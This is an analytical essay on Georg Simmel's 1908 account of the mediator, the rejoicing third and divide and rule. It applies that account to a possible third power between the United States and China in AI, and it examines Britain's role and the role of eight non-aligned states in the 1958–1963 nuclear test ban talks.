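# The rejoicing third, the mediator and divide-and-rule in three-party rivalry

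## What a third party changes, and Simmel's mediator (1908)

In a three-party rivalry, two parties compete or quarrel and a third deals with both. The third can act as a mediator and help the other two agree. It can also be a rejoicing third (*tertius gaudens* in Latin), which profits from a division it did not cause, or it can divide and rule, creating and maintaining the division for its own gain. The German sociologist Georg Simmel described these three roles in 1908. They now also apply to artificial intelligence, where the United States and China lead and compete with each other. If a third power came to matter there, would it gain more by exploiting the rivalry or by mediating safety agreements between the two?

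The two governments have begun to talk about AI directly, with no third party involved. In September 2026 they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He did not expect the competition to end. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

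A third AI pole is a state or bloc, other than the United States and China, with enough control over AI or its inputs, such as chips, to change what both of them do. A country that could sway only one of them would not count, however large its AI industry.

Simmel (1858–1918) taught philosophy at the university in his native Berlin for twenty-nine years without a salary, and got a full chair only in 1914, at Strasbourg. His argument about groups of three is in the second chapter of *Soziologie* (1908), his main work of sociology. The chapter is about how the number of members shapes a group. Kurt H. Wolff translated it into English in *The Sociology of Georg Simmel* (1950). A shorter draft had appeared in two parts in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1902 as *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, and Simmel announced it there as a chapter of a forthcoming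 book. *Simmel's Treatise on the Triad (1908)* (Nooteboom, 2006) traces later research on third parties in networks back to the 1908 chapter.

At the start of the 1902 draft, Simmel separates the content of social life (economic, religious, domestic, political) from its form, the way people act on one another. The same form can occur with very different contents, so an argument about a family can also apply to a pair of governments. He adds that the patterns he finds in pairs of people are just as typical of pairs of families or states. He therefore moves from a marriage to a labour dispute to a military alliance within a few pages and treats all of them as evidence for one point.

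Simmel's evidence is loose. He gives examples, many in a single sentence, and does not test his claims. He conceded that his selection of problems and examples in *Soziologie* was haphazard by any ideal standard, and he compared his pure types to figures drawn in geometry, which real matter never quite fits. The chapter is best read as a set of mechanisms that could operate among three parties, and whether they do in a given case is a separate question.

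### From two members to three

A dyad is a group of two and a triad is a group of three. (Both words are Wolff's; Simmel wrote of a "union of two" and an "association of three".) A dyad has no existence apart from its members, and either can end it by leaving. In Simmel's phrase, "for its life, it needs both, but for its death, only one." In a larger group, people can pass their duties to the collective or do things in its name that they would be ashamed to do as individuals. In a dyad, a member can shift blame only to the other, who can refuse it at once. Simmel allows exceptions for marriage, which has a traditional form that no couple invented, and for business partnership, which has a firm to which both partners owe something. In both cases, the pair deals with something above its two members.

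A third member makes a majority possible, since two can outvote one, and lets the group survive if one member leaves. Simmel's example is Napoleon. Simmel thought Napoleon found a consulate of three more convenient than one of two because he had to win over only one colleague to dominate the other legally, and so in effect dominated both. Simmel infers that people with a marked individuality but little strength to defend it prefer dyads, where nobody can outvote them.

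A third party also adds indirect ties. In a triad of A, B and C, A and B keep their direct relation but gain another that runs through C. Where A and B have no point of contact, each may have one with C. Where they have a dispute that they cannot settle, C may be able to accommodate it. C's arrival therefore changes the relation between A and B, so adding up the three pairs describes the triad poorly. Nooteboom notes that even studies of networks among firms had mostly treated a network as a sum of pairs.

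But C can also come between A and B, and Simmel uses a small scheme to show how. A and B look at a landscape and share a feeling, *m*. A also has a reaction *n*, and B a reaction *x*, that the other does not share. This does no harm, because each treats the other's extra reaction as a private matter. Then C joins them and shares *n* with A and *x* with B. Simmel thinks the company now splits into three parties of two and loses its common mood, even though C has something in common with everybody. C divides A from B without any ill will on anyone's part, merely by having a separate bond with each.

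In the 1902 draft Simmel states this as a general rule: mediation comes between the parties it connects, and so "separates in the very act of uniting them." For example, a cold couple may not want a child because it would bind them more closely than they wish, while a passionate couple may not want one because it would stand between them. In the book he adds the image of a bridge, which joins two banks and also makes the distance between them measurable. He concludes that unnecessary mediation does harm. If he is right, two powers that already have a working direct line have little use for a mediator and some reason to resent one. A mediator between Washington and Beijing would therefore have to offer something that their own dialogue lacks.

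Simmel claims that a fourth member changes a group far less than the third did. A marriage with one child differs completely from a childless marriage, but a second child makes a smaller difference. A single servant and the employer tend to become attached to each other, but when there are two servants, each has an ally, and they begin to notice what separates them both from the master. France's position in Europe changed at once when it drew close to Russia, and he thought a third or fourth ally would have changed it little.

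Several of his other examples do not fit the claim well. He cites Voltaire's remark that two rival sects cause a state troubles that two hundred never could, and he says that a man with two wives faces conflicts that fade when there are more. In those cases, going beyond three does change the situation, by making it calmer. Together, the examples support the narrower claim that two contending camps under or beside a third party make an especially tense arrangement, and that the tension may drop once there are many camps. Simmel also grants that some military and economic advantages arise only when a set of allies is complete. An arms limit that worked only if every capable state signed it would be one such case, and the fourth and fifth members would then matter a great deal.

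In Simmel's account, parents often act as one unit, so a family with one child is in many respects still a dyad, and it is the second child who brings in the effects of a third party. The number of parties therefore depends on how many act as units. A bloc of many states is one party when its members act together and several when they do not.

Simmel derives three typical formations from the triad: the impartial third (mediator or arbitrator), the rejoicing third, and divide and rule. Spykman reported in *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925), an early summary in English, that larger groups exclude all three. Simmel's own claim is weaker: in groups of more than three, the formations are either impossible or grow in size without changing their type. For example, several parties can share the work of mediation to different degrees, which he regards as a technical refinement of the same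 formation.

### How a mediator works

A mediator helps two others agree and leaves the decision to them. Simmel's example is the English boards of conciliation of his time, on which workers and employers negotiated under a chairman who belonged to neither side. The mediator withdraws after bringing the two into direct contact.

Simmel states at the outset that a mediator can succeed only if each party believes that the situation itself justifies peace and makes peace advantageous. In the 1902 draft he says more bluntly that mediation works when "the real situation in itself justifies peace." So the facts must favour an agreement before the mediator arrives, but the parties may not yet believe that they do, and a mediator can convince them. If one side would do better by fighting on, a calmer restatement of the other side's case will not change that.

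Simmel mentions as obvious that mediators clear up misunderstandings and appeal to good will. He concentrates on what happens to a claim when a third person carries it. If A angrily makes a demand and the mediator reports it to B in neutral words, B gets the content without the tone and has less cause to answer in kind. When two parties confront each other directly, each one's anger provokes the other until relations break down. A neutral messenger interrupts this escalation because a feeling that accompanies a thought usually weakens when the thought passes to another person. Simmel observes the same thing in letters of recommendation, which lose their effect after passing through several hands even though the wording hasn't changed.

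The mediator also changes how each side speaks. Both want to win the mediator over, and Simmel thinks they can hope to do so only on objective grounds, because the mediator guides the talks but gives no verdict. He does not explain why the lack of a verdict has this effect. Presumably each side has reason to use any means to win over a judge who will rule for one of them, whereas a mediator can only pass a good argument on to the other side.

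At this point the conflict has changed from a clash of wills, in which each side simply wanted what the other refused to give, into a difference of argument. People can compare, weigh and bargain with arguments in a way that they cannot with bare wants. Simmel says that each party grasps only now what the other "must insist upon." The mediator takes each side's claim, however heated, and passes it to the other as a statement about the matter in dispute.

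Communicating through a mediator has a drawback that Simmel partly acknowledges. It filters out feelings that prop up weak reasons, but people often need those feelings to act on good reasons too. A message that comes through a third party may therefore be accurate and still prompt nobody to act. That is an advantage when the message is a grievance, but it would be a defect in an urgent warning. The direct channel for serious AI incidents that Bessent described avoids this problem.

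Simmel counts ordinary members of a group as mediators, as well as official ones. In any triad, from three people talking for an hour to a family, two members will at some point disagree and the third will soften the disagreement, perhaps only by a gesture or a way of listening. The role passes around the group, so a member who mediates one dispute may need a mediator in the next. His account does not reserve the role for the weakest member or for an outsider.

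Simmel also remarks that mediation "requires time and leisure", in a passage on why excited periods split people into two camps. When events move quickly, groups reach sharp decisions sooner, the slogan "who is not for me is against me" spreads, and parties in the middle lose influence. In quiet times people can stay indifferent, or shift their position gradually without anyone noticing. Simmel doesn't specify how fast events must move to prevent mediation. Still, his remark counts against any plan to mediate after a crisis has started, and it suggests that the pace of a contest matters to a mediator as much as its bitterness.

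An arbitrator is a third party to whom the two others hand over the decision. Simmel contrasts this with mediation, in which the parties keep control over ending the conflict. He describes the arbitrator as the parties' wish for peace personified, which gives the arbitrator unusual power over them. Arbitration also requires more trust than a court does, because it can begin only if both sides already believe the arbitrator is fair. A plaintiff goes to court believing the ruling will be just, by which Simmel says the plaintiff means favourable, but the defendant has to appear whether or not he trusts the judge.

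According to Simmel, governments carefully distinguish mediation from arbitration in diplomacy. Lending good offices to two other states is quite different from ruling between them at their request. In daily life the two roles blur, and a friend who steps into a quarrel may do some of each. The difference is large for rival great powers, since accepting a mediator commits them only to talks, while accepting an arbitrator means agreeing in advance to a result they may dislike.

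### Impartial from a distance, impartial from close by

A third party can be impartial because it has no stake in the dispute or because it has an equal stake in both sides. Simmel thinks the mediator's experience is very different in these two cases.

Distance is the simpler condition. In an English labour dispute the chairman could not be a worker or an employer, so he could weigh both positions by intellect alone. But someone who cared nothing for the people involved would not take on the job, so the ideal mediator is detached from the issue but cares about the parties. Among states, a distant mediator likewise needs a reason to care whether the two rivals settle, even if it does not care on whose terms.

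Equal closeness occurs when the third party belongs in some way to both camps. Bishops could sometimes intervene between the secular ruler of their diocese and the pope. An official who knows his district well may be the best person to settle a dispute between the district and the state that employs him, and someone who comes from one group and lives in another may be able to mediate between them. Such people understand both sides from within. But each side can see the mediator's tie to the other, and nobody can verify that the mediator's interests balance. Simmel says that both parties often doubt it.

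The third's situation gets worse when the third is attached to the parties themselves, through love, duty or habit, and the matter in dispute is only a pretext for a deeper incompatibility, as in the family quarrels Simmel has in mind. The mediator's method then fails, because it depends on turning the quarrel into a difference over facts and claims, and these are not the real cause of the conflict. The third can neither settle the conflict nor leave it, and Simmel writes that this can crush the third far more than taking a side would have. For this reason, parties who are free to choose prefer a mediator who is equally uninterested to one who is equally interested, other things being equal. Medieval Italian cities often brought in judges from elsewhere to be sure that the judges had no part in local feuds.

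A third AI pole would probably be close to the two rivals rather than detached from them. By definition, it can change what both rivals do, and states mostly get this influence through trade, supply or alliance, all of which give them something to lose. A small state with no AI industry and no exports that either rival needs could come nearer to the English chairman's detachment, but it would not be a pole. On Simmel's account, the powers best able to make the rivals listen are the ones whose impartiality the rivals have most reason to doubt. He does not claim that such mediators always fail, and his bishops sometimes succeeded. The family case is also a poor match for states, which can have interests in two rivals without the personal bonds that make the mediator's position tragic.

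Impartiality can also harm the group. Simmel expects the most intelligent members to lean towards it, since a cool mind finds merit and fault on both sides. If they stand aside when the group has to choose, they leave the choice to more foolish or more prejudiced people. He mentions that disapproval of neutral conduct goes back to Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, and considers this disapproval healthier than a mere suspicion of cowardice. On this view, a neutral third party helps the group only if it does some mediating.

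Simmel hardly discusses what the mediator gains. He says that mediators and arbitrators wish to save the group from splitting up, and he treats them as a means to the group's ends. But in one of his historical examples, the third party is rewarded. In medieval England, as he tells it, the crown and the great barons, together with the prelates, had worn each other out with clashes and abuses of power. Both came to believe that only a third element could end this, so they called representatives of the lesser vassals, the freemen, the counties and the cities to their councils. The newcomers helped the two older powers use their strength for the state instead of against each other. Unlike the chairman of a conciliation board, they did not withdraw afterwards, and their place in the councils was the beginning of the House of Commons.

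## Simmel's rejoicing third and divide and rule (1908)

Simmel's rejoicing third uses the quarrel between the other two, and its own dealings with each of them, purely for its own ends. The three parties need not have had any earlier connection. Two of them may fall out, and the third may take advantage. Simmel expects such arrangements to be unstable and brief, though they can be very lively while they last.

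### Four ways to gain from a quarrel

Simmel mentions two passive forms only briefly because the three parties hardly interact in them. In one, the rivals hold each other in check, and the third takes, without having to bargain, something that one of them would otherwise have denied it. Neither rival wants the third to have it, but each needs its own strength to oppose the other.

In the other passive form, one rival favours the third to hurt its opponent. Simmel thinks the English laws protecting workers came partly from the Tories' spite against Liberal manufacturers, and that much charity comes from competition for popularity. He finds this a petty kind of generosity. He also notes that favouring an opponent's friend can annoy the opponent, as can favouring his enemy, so the third may benefit whichever side it is closer to. The workers got real protection without taking the initiative,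 but a third in this position has little say over what it gets, or for how long, since that depends on what hurts the other rival.

In the two active forms, the third gives one side practical support and gets something in return. The forms differ in whether the hostility or the bidding came first. Two parties who are already enemies may each bid for the third's help against the other, as when two hostile alliances court the same state. The fight really starts when the third joins one of them. In the other form, two parties merely want the same favour from the third, as when suppliers compete for a buyer's only contract. The bidding itself can make them enemies, and the third's decision usually ends the matter because there is nothing left to win.

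The rivalry between the United States and China did not begin as a competition for any third country's favour, so on Simmel's scheme a third AI pole that finally chose a side would be more likely to intensify the contest than to settle it. In both active forms, the third party has its advantage before it chooses, while it can still set conditions for its decision.

### How three votes can decide

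The third does not have to be strong. Suppose an assembly of 100 members decides by majority, so 51 votes win. Party A has 49 votes, party B has 48 and party C has 3. Neither A nor B can pass anything alone, but C's votes would bring A to 52 or B to 51, so C decides who wins whenever A and B disagree. If two votes move from B to A, the count becomes 51, 46 and 3. A then wins alone, and C's votes cannot change the result, although C still has 3.

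C is decisive when A's lead over B is smaller than C's total. C has 3, so it is decisive in the first count, where A leads by 1, but not in the second, where A leads by 5. Simmel makes the same point without numbers: the strength the third party needs depends entirely on how the other two compare, and if they are nearly equal, a very small addition is enough. He uses this to explain how small parliamentary parties can set severe terms for their support.

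Any two of these three parties have a majority, including A and B, who have 97 votes between them. On the vote counts alone, A could play B and C off against each other just as C does with A and B. C is better placed only because A and B refuse to ally with each other.

Simmel thinks something similar can happen when large states are in conflict and a small one has not yet taken sides. The comparison is loose because a war or a technological race has no threshold like the majority in an assembly, where one vote above half wins everything. A small addition to one of two equal sides may therefore change very little.

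Strong thirds profit too, often without using their strength, because even a latent tension between the other two gives value to the possibility that the third will join one side. Simmel cites England at the beginning of the modern period, when it had stopped seeking possessions on the continent but could always intervene there. In the sixteenth century, people said that France and Spain were the scales of the European balance and that England was its tongue, or its holder. In the 1902 draft, Simmel adds a qualification, left out of the book, that power held only in reserve loses much of its effect, so a state must have a good deal of it to begin with. A state that hopes to influence two great powers merely by staying uncommitted needs far more power than a party that gets its way by casting its three votes.

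### What the advantage depends on

The third must be free to choose either side. Simmel thought large parties seldom have this freedom, because their programmes and their relations with each other commit them. In his view, very unusual circumstances had given it to the Centre Party in the German parliaments for some decades. The party's principles bound it on only a small share of questions, so it could vote either way on protective tariffs, labour laws or military spending.

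The Social Democrats had no such freedom, and a party whose vote everyone can predict gets nothing for it from either side. Their principles obliged them to oppose a tariff on wheat, so no Agrarian would offer them concessions to support it, and no Liberal needed to offer any to secure their opposition. Both would offer concessions to the Centre.

Simmel's *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II* (1896) had described the same freedom among English labourers, most of whom had until recently felt no need for a party of their own. The existing parties competed for their support, and the labourers often decided which of them won. A labour party would have needed a programme, and its supporters could no longer have switched sides at will. Medieval vassals had a comparable advantage over bondsmen, who could have only one master. A vassal could take land from several lords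 and swear loyalty to each, which made him more secure against any one of them.

The third must also be able to attach terms to its choice. Simmel thinks a woman with two suitors mostly can't, because her feelings decide between them and she cannot set conditions on something her will does not control. He puts the buying public in a competitive market at the opposite extreme. Buyers choose almost entirely by price and quality, and sellers try to anticipate what they want, so buyers don't even have to bargain. In a 1903 article, which Helle (2008) introduces in *Soziologie der Konkurrenz*, Simmel included the third's benefit in his definition of competition as a struggle "to the advantage of a third person", who is usually the customer.

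Liljenberg (2005), in *The Austrian Tertius Gaudens*, argues that a buyer's advantage shrinks as "supplier specificity" rises, meaning the closeness of the buyer's relationship with a particular supplier. If the buyer's sites, equipment or skills suit only that supplier, switching is expensive and a threat to switch is less credible. The paper's argument is theoretical and it presents no data, but the mechanism would work in much the same way for a country. If a country had built its AI industry around one rival's chips and software, neither rival would have much reason to believe its declaration of neutrality.

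The Roman bishops fit these conditions less well. In the early church, Simmel writes, bishops in dispute with other bishops asked their Roman colleague for help, and he always took the side of whoever asked. Their opponents then had to turn to Rome as well, so as not to have it against them from the start. Over time the bishop of Rome went from being an ally whom both sides wanted to being close to an arbitrator, with a customary right to decide such disputes. Unlike the Centre Party, which chose between the sides case by case, he followed a fixed rule, and he gained jurisdiction because the rule made it dangerous to stay away from him.

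Simmel says that the longer and more violently the fortunes of two rivals swing, the more a third party gains by staying where it is. He knew of no bigger example than the medieval Catholic Church as a whole among the quarrelling secular powers. In 1896 he had described a smaller one in France, where weak governments had replaced one another quickly since the fall of Napoleon I. Each government courted the masses, and citizens came to feel important because the citizens had outlasted them all.

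A third party also thinks more calmly than the two who are fighting. Simmel had said the same of the mediator. The rejoicing third's calm helps it profit, or at least lets it feel mildly, ironically superior to people who risk so much for something that seems so unimportant to it.

### A third with nothing to withhold

A third party with no power of its own is in the opposite position. Simmel compares it to a servant with two masters, each of whom demands all of the servant's strength and blames the servant for what the other forced it to do. His examples are the children of parents who don't get on and a petty state that depends equally on two powerful neighbours. When such neighbours come into conflict, they often crush the state between them in pursuing their interests.

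The result reverses as soon as the third has any power and some freedom in using it. Simmel describes small states both with and without this power and freedom, so size alone doesn't decide the result. The party with 3 votes out of 100 is tiny, but it can give or refuse its votes, and the larger parties cannot take them by force. A much larger country that could not refuse either neighbour anything would have no such choice to bargain with. A country between two AI powers would need to control something that both want and neither can simply take.

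### How the advantage ends

The third party loses its position when the other two unite. This can happen even if the two were never enemies, because Simmel says that a mere difference between them can be enough for a third to exploit, and that hostility is only the most common case.

Simmel gives the example of a peasant who owes his landlord a duty. If two peasants take over the holding and share the duty, each thinks mainly of having less to do than the first peasant had, and is less careful about the exact amount. So the landlord can ask each for a little more than half. If the whole duty was ten days' work, he might ask each for six days and get twelve. In 1751 the authorities in Bohemia had to forbid lords to do this when they divided holdings.

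The English kings after the Norman conquest profited from a difference in law. William the Conqueror found Anglo-Saxon laws that he wished to respect, and his Normans brought their own. The two sets of laws did not fit together, so the people had no common body of rights to assert against the king, and he could largely override both sets. As the two nations merged, the royal power that rested on their division steadily declined.

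Rivals can also combine against the third party while remaining rivals. A buyer is almost independent of each seller but completely dependent on all of them together, so a coalition of sellers would immediately reverse the relationship. Liljenberg describes a model by Snyder (1996) in which a large buyer defends itself by postponing its purchases and then offering one big order. The sellers give it volume discounts, which undermine any joint attempt to keep prices up. The threat of such an order can have the same effect.

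The third party's advantage can also end without a merger or a coalition, if a rule settles the matter in dispute. Simmel's example comes from English industry. New kinds of work kept appearing that belonged to no existing trade, and shipbuilders fought with carpenters, and plumbers with blacksmiths, over the right to do them. A trade would stop work as soon as it thought another had encroached on its work. These strikes cost the employer a great deal, but they also put the workers morally in the wrong and let him make any trade give way by threatening to hand the disputed job to a different one. Each trade feared that its competitor would do the job for less and lower the standard wage.

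The obvious remedy was to divide the work between the trades, but this could fail. On the Tyne in 1890, an arbitrator spent five and a half months dividing 168 disputed tasks between joiners and shipwrights. The joiners, who had proposed him, rejected the result and stayed off work for fourteen weeks.

Simmel reports a different proposal, under which the unions and the federated employers would agree on a standard wage for each kind of work, and each employer could then give the work to whichever trade he liked. The employer could no longer use that choice to lower wages, even if relations between the trades did not improve. Simmel overstates the case when he concludes that the excluded trade would in principle have nothing to fear. Its members would still lose the job, and the Tyne unions were fighting to keep as many members as possible in work.

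Two governments could do the same to a third. If Washington and Beijing agreed on identical minimum safety conditions for every country that bought their most advanced AI systems, a buyer could still choose between them, but it could no longer get laxer conditions from one by threatening to go to the other. They could do this while remaining rivals, so a third party that profited from their rivalry would have reason to watch their agreements on single issues as closely as their general relations.

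### Divide and rule, from prevention to war

In divide and rule (*divide et impera*), the third party itself creates the conflict. Simmel starts with two parties who are united against a third, or who at least depend on each other in dealing with it. The third party turns them against each other. They then either balance each other, which leaves it free to pursue its interests, or weaken each other until neither can resist it.

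Simmel arranges his cases on a scale, and at the mild end a ruler forbids associations among people who may not even wish to form any. Because revolutionaries try to unite as many people as they can, rulers conclude, illogically but understandably, that everyone who unites is dangerous. The Roman governor Pliny wrote to the emperor Trajan that the Christians were dangerous only because they formed an association. The Anglo-Norman kings applied the idea to land. They scattered each great vassal's estates, in some cases across seventeen to twenty-one shires, so that no vassal could build up a great principality like those on the continent.

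Preventing an alliance matters more to the third party when the others already want to unite. Employers in Simmel's time often refused to discuss wages with anyone who was not on their own payroll. An outside negotiator had nothing to fear or hope for from the employer and could speak for several trades at once, so employers kept the trades apart by refusing to meet him. Some employers' associations required their members to refuse. Simmel thought that collective contracts for a whole trade would end this practice, much as the standard wage would stop employers from playing one trade off against another.

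Further along the scale, the third party makes the other two jealous of each other. Simmel reports that when the Incas conquered a tribe, they divided it into two roughly equal halves and put a chief over each, one ranked slightly above the other. He explains that two chiefs of equal rank could have shared the leadership of a revolt, or one could have agreed to serve under the other for practical reasons. If one had ranked far above the other, nobody would have disputed his command. With a small difference, the higher chief would insist on leading, and the lower one would not feel inferior enough to accept it.

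Provoking jealousy does not always divide people. Simmel mentions an attempt to set Aboriginal Australians against one another with unequal gifts, which failed because the recipients shared everything among themselves. In the 1902 draft he says the technique works best on people who already have property, office or rank, because these give them something to be jealous about.

Distrust can divide much larger groups. The government of Venice invited its citizens to denounce anyone suspicious, so nobody could be sure whether a close acquaintance was working for the state inquisition. A conspiracy needs many people who trust each other, and Simmel credits this system with the near absence of open revolt in the city's later history. He does not consider other possible explanations.

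The crudest form of divide and rule is to start an actual fight, sometimes only to gain something outside it. One of three candidates for a post may provoke the other two into slandering each other until neither can be appointed. Venice wanted the estates of nobles on the mainland, so it gave high titles to young or minor noblemen. This outraged their elders and superiors, the two sides came to blows, and the government legally confiscated the estates of the guilty. Simmel says that the less visible the third party's role in such a fight is, the more fully the other two will ruin each other.

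Both victims would plainly do better to unite against the third. Simmel argues that they don't because their hostility does not rest on a real clash of interests. The third first uses slander, flattery and raised hopes to stir up a general readiness to fight, and people in that state will accept a substitute for the opponent they ought to have. If Simmel is right, the divider stirs up the same anger that a mediator would turn into claims people can compare. A party that compared its interests calmly would soon see who was profiting from its quarrel.

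At the extreme, the third party wants to dominate the other two and may get them to do all the fighting. Simmel repeats the saying that England could gain India only by means of India. He thinks that similar parties do each other the most damage, because each knows exactly where the other is weak.

If the third has to join the fight, it supports one party until the other is beaten, and then turns on its former ally. Simmel advises supporting the stronger of the two, or at least sparing it, as Rome spared Athens and Sparta while it subdued Greece. The weaker party becomes resentful and the stronger one overconfident, which keeps them apart. He also describes a powerful industrialist with two smaller competitors. The industrialist agrees on prices or output with the larger of the two, which ruins the smaller one. Then he undersells his partner, who has no ally left.

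This last method, unlike the rejoicing third's, requires the third party to be able to beat the stronger rival alone after helping it win. Simmel's Rome and his industrialist could both do this. A party with 3 votes can profit from a rivalry between parties with 49 and 48, but it could not help the larger destroy the smaller and then defeat the survivor. Nor could a third AI pole weaker than both the United States and China. If it helped one destroy the other, it would be left facing a single dominant power with no rival to play against it.

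### Where the two roles meet

Simmel admits that he cannot always separate divide and rule from the rejoicing third in practice, and the same forms appear under both headings. A third party gains passively when two rivals hold each other in check, but if the third party arranged the stalemate, Simmel counts it as divide and rule. The employer on the Tyne did not start the quarrels between the trades, yet each time he threatened one trade with another, he gave them another reason to distrust each other. In Liljenberg's classification, a buyer who tells two suppliers that they must bid against each other for every order from now on is a rejoicing third. But the suppliers might otherwise have ignored each other, so on a strict reading the buyer created the rivalry.

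Defining divide and rule as deliberately creating or maintaining a division settles some of these cases, since it covers both the employer who starts a quarrel and the one who keeps it going. It is still hard to know what a third party intended. Simmel's most skilful dividers leave no visible trace, so an outsider who sees only two exhausted rivals and a prosperous third cannot tell which role the third played. What the third party did when the rivals began to make peace would be clearer evidence. A country that sold to both the United States and China, and simply lost some business when their AI dialogue made progress, would have been a rejoicing third, whereas one that worked to make the dialogue fail would be practising divide and rule.

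## Third parties in the nuclear test ban talks, 1958–1963

The nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 are the closest historical case of third parties working for a safety agreement between two rivals who could not verify each other's conduct. The rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain, an American ally with its own nuclear weapons, took part throughout. In 1962 eight states outside both alliances submitted a proposal, and private citizens carried messages between the two leaders.

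The talks began largely because people feared fallout, the radioactive dust scattered by nuclear explosions in the open air. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific released about 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified US documents with commentary, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. The three then suspended testing while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The suspension lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed.

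### Earthquakes and inspectors

Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away by sampling the air. They had to detect underground tests mainly by their seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection.

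According to a declassified official history, the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), the United States thought seismic signals alone would leave a significant number of underground events unidentified, so it wanted a limited number of on-site inspections each year to deter or catch cheating. The Soviet Union claimed that each country's own instruments were enough.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspection as spying. He had some grounds, since President Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors verifying the ban "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" compared with the United States.

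Khrushchev also objected to who would be in charge. The Americans wanted a single administrator to run a worldwide detection system. He replied that the proposed controls would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party", according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the US State Department's digest of its arms control records for 1961–63. The Soviets asked for a three-man body instead. An administrator who can order inspections has some of an arbitrator's power, which Moscow would not give to anyone.

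In February 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested that each side accept a fixed number of inspections a year. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Eisenhower that May, because it would remove the need to vote on each inspection. He named no figure but thought that "no large number would be necessary."

In June 1959 American officials were discussing 100 inspections a year. They later settled on 20, which would have let them check about a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. TIME's chronology of the talks dates the first Soviet offer of three inspections to August 1960 and its withdrawal to November 1961, when Moscow complained of "NATO spies".

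| Date | Inspections a year the West asked for | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | about 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | no new figure | none |

In private the gap was smaller still. Burr and Montford found that President Kennedy would have considered six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work. But Khrushchev wanted to agree on a number first, thinking the details would then be easy, while Kennedy and Macmillan would not fix a number until the two sides had settled most of the details.

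The American demand also rested partly on a mistake. In January 1959 US scientists announced that new data from underground tests made it much harder to tell explosions from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegation objected. The Air Force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes happened in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

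### Britain as an ally and a go-between

Britain obtained American help with its nuclear weapons before it promoted a test ban. Macmillan wanted information on weapon design, and Eisenhower's agreement in August 1958 to provide it secured Britain's part in the suspension of tests. Britain had also resisted a ban until it could finish testing its first hydrogen bombs.

After that, Macmillan pressed Washington to ask for less verification. Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised Eisenhower, worried in November 1958 that the British would "settle for substantially less than we will" on verification. In March 1959 Macmillan flew to Washington and urged Eisenhower not to bring the new seismic data into the talks. His reason was political, but the advice was better than he could have known because the data were wrong.

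On the same visit he argued against any ban that left out underground tests, because countries that wanted the bomb could use the loophole. His concern about the spread of nuclear weapons may have been sincere, but Britain also stood to gain. It already had the bomb, so a complete ban would have protected its position as one of the few nuclear powers. Within weeks he supported an American offer to ban atmospheric tests first, which Khrushchev rejected.

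Macmillan had his best leverage in the winter of 1961–62, when Kennedy wanted to resume atmospheric tests and asked to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, partly to avoid the bad publicity of an atmospheric test in the United States. Macmillan asked what the tests were for, then agreed, but wanted Kennedy to combine the announcement with a new disarmament initiative. Britain had something the United States needed, which is Simmel's condition for a small third party to have any influence, but the tests still went ahead, from April to November 1962.

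In 1962 Britain also put forward its own plan in Geneva, with fewer inspections than the American one. Kennedy feared that rejecting it would make the United States look like the obstacle. He considered going along with the British and letting Moscow take the blame, because he was fairly sure the Soviets would refuse any plan with inspections, as they then did.

Macmillan's last contribution was a joint letter with Kennedy to Khrushchev, offering to send senior representatives to Moscow with the authority to speak for them (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). The talks made little progress until Khrushchev accepted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

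Britain had much more influence on Washington than on Moscow. It could soften American demands and help draft American offers, but the Soviet Union had no reason to treat it as neutral. Simmel thought that rivals doubt a mediator who has ties to both of them, whereas Britain was openly tied to one, and it negotiated and signed the treaty as a party. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that both American and British scientists wanted inspections so that they could bring in spies.

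### The eight-nation memorandum

The eight non-aligned states were closer to neutral. They joined five NATO members and five Warsaw Pact members in a new disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in March 1962, though France refused to take its seat. The eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic. The previous autumn, India had asked the UN General Assembly to call for a test ban without any inspection. The Kennedy administration replied that the right way to achieve a ban was a treaty among the countries able to test.

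On 16 April 1962 the eight submitted a joint memorandum. The British minister Edward Heath told Parliament that it called for an end to all nuclear weapons tests, in the atmosphere and underground (Hansard, 1962). The eight proposed to build on countries' existing observation stations and to create an international commission of scientists to assess suspicious events. A country where such an event occurred would have to give the commission the facts, and could invite it to visit the site.

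The Soviet and American delegations disagreed over the word "could." The Soviets took it to mean that inspectors would come only if the host country invited them. The Americans told Washington that this reading was incorrect, in a cable published by the Office of the Historian as *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. Under the Soviet reading, a country that had cheated could keep the commission out, while under the American reading, the eight had endorsed the inspections that Khrushchev was refusing.

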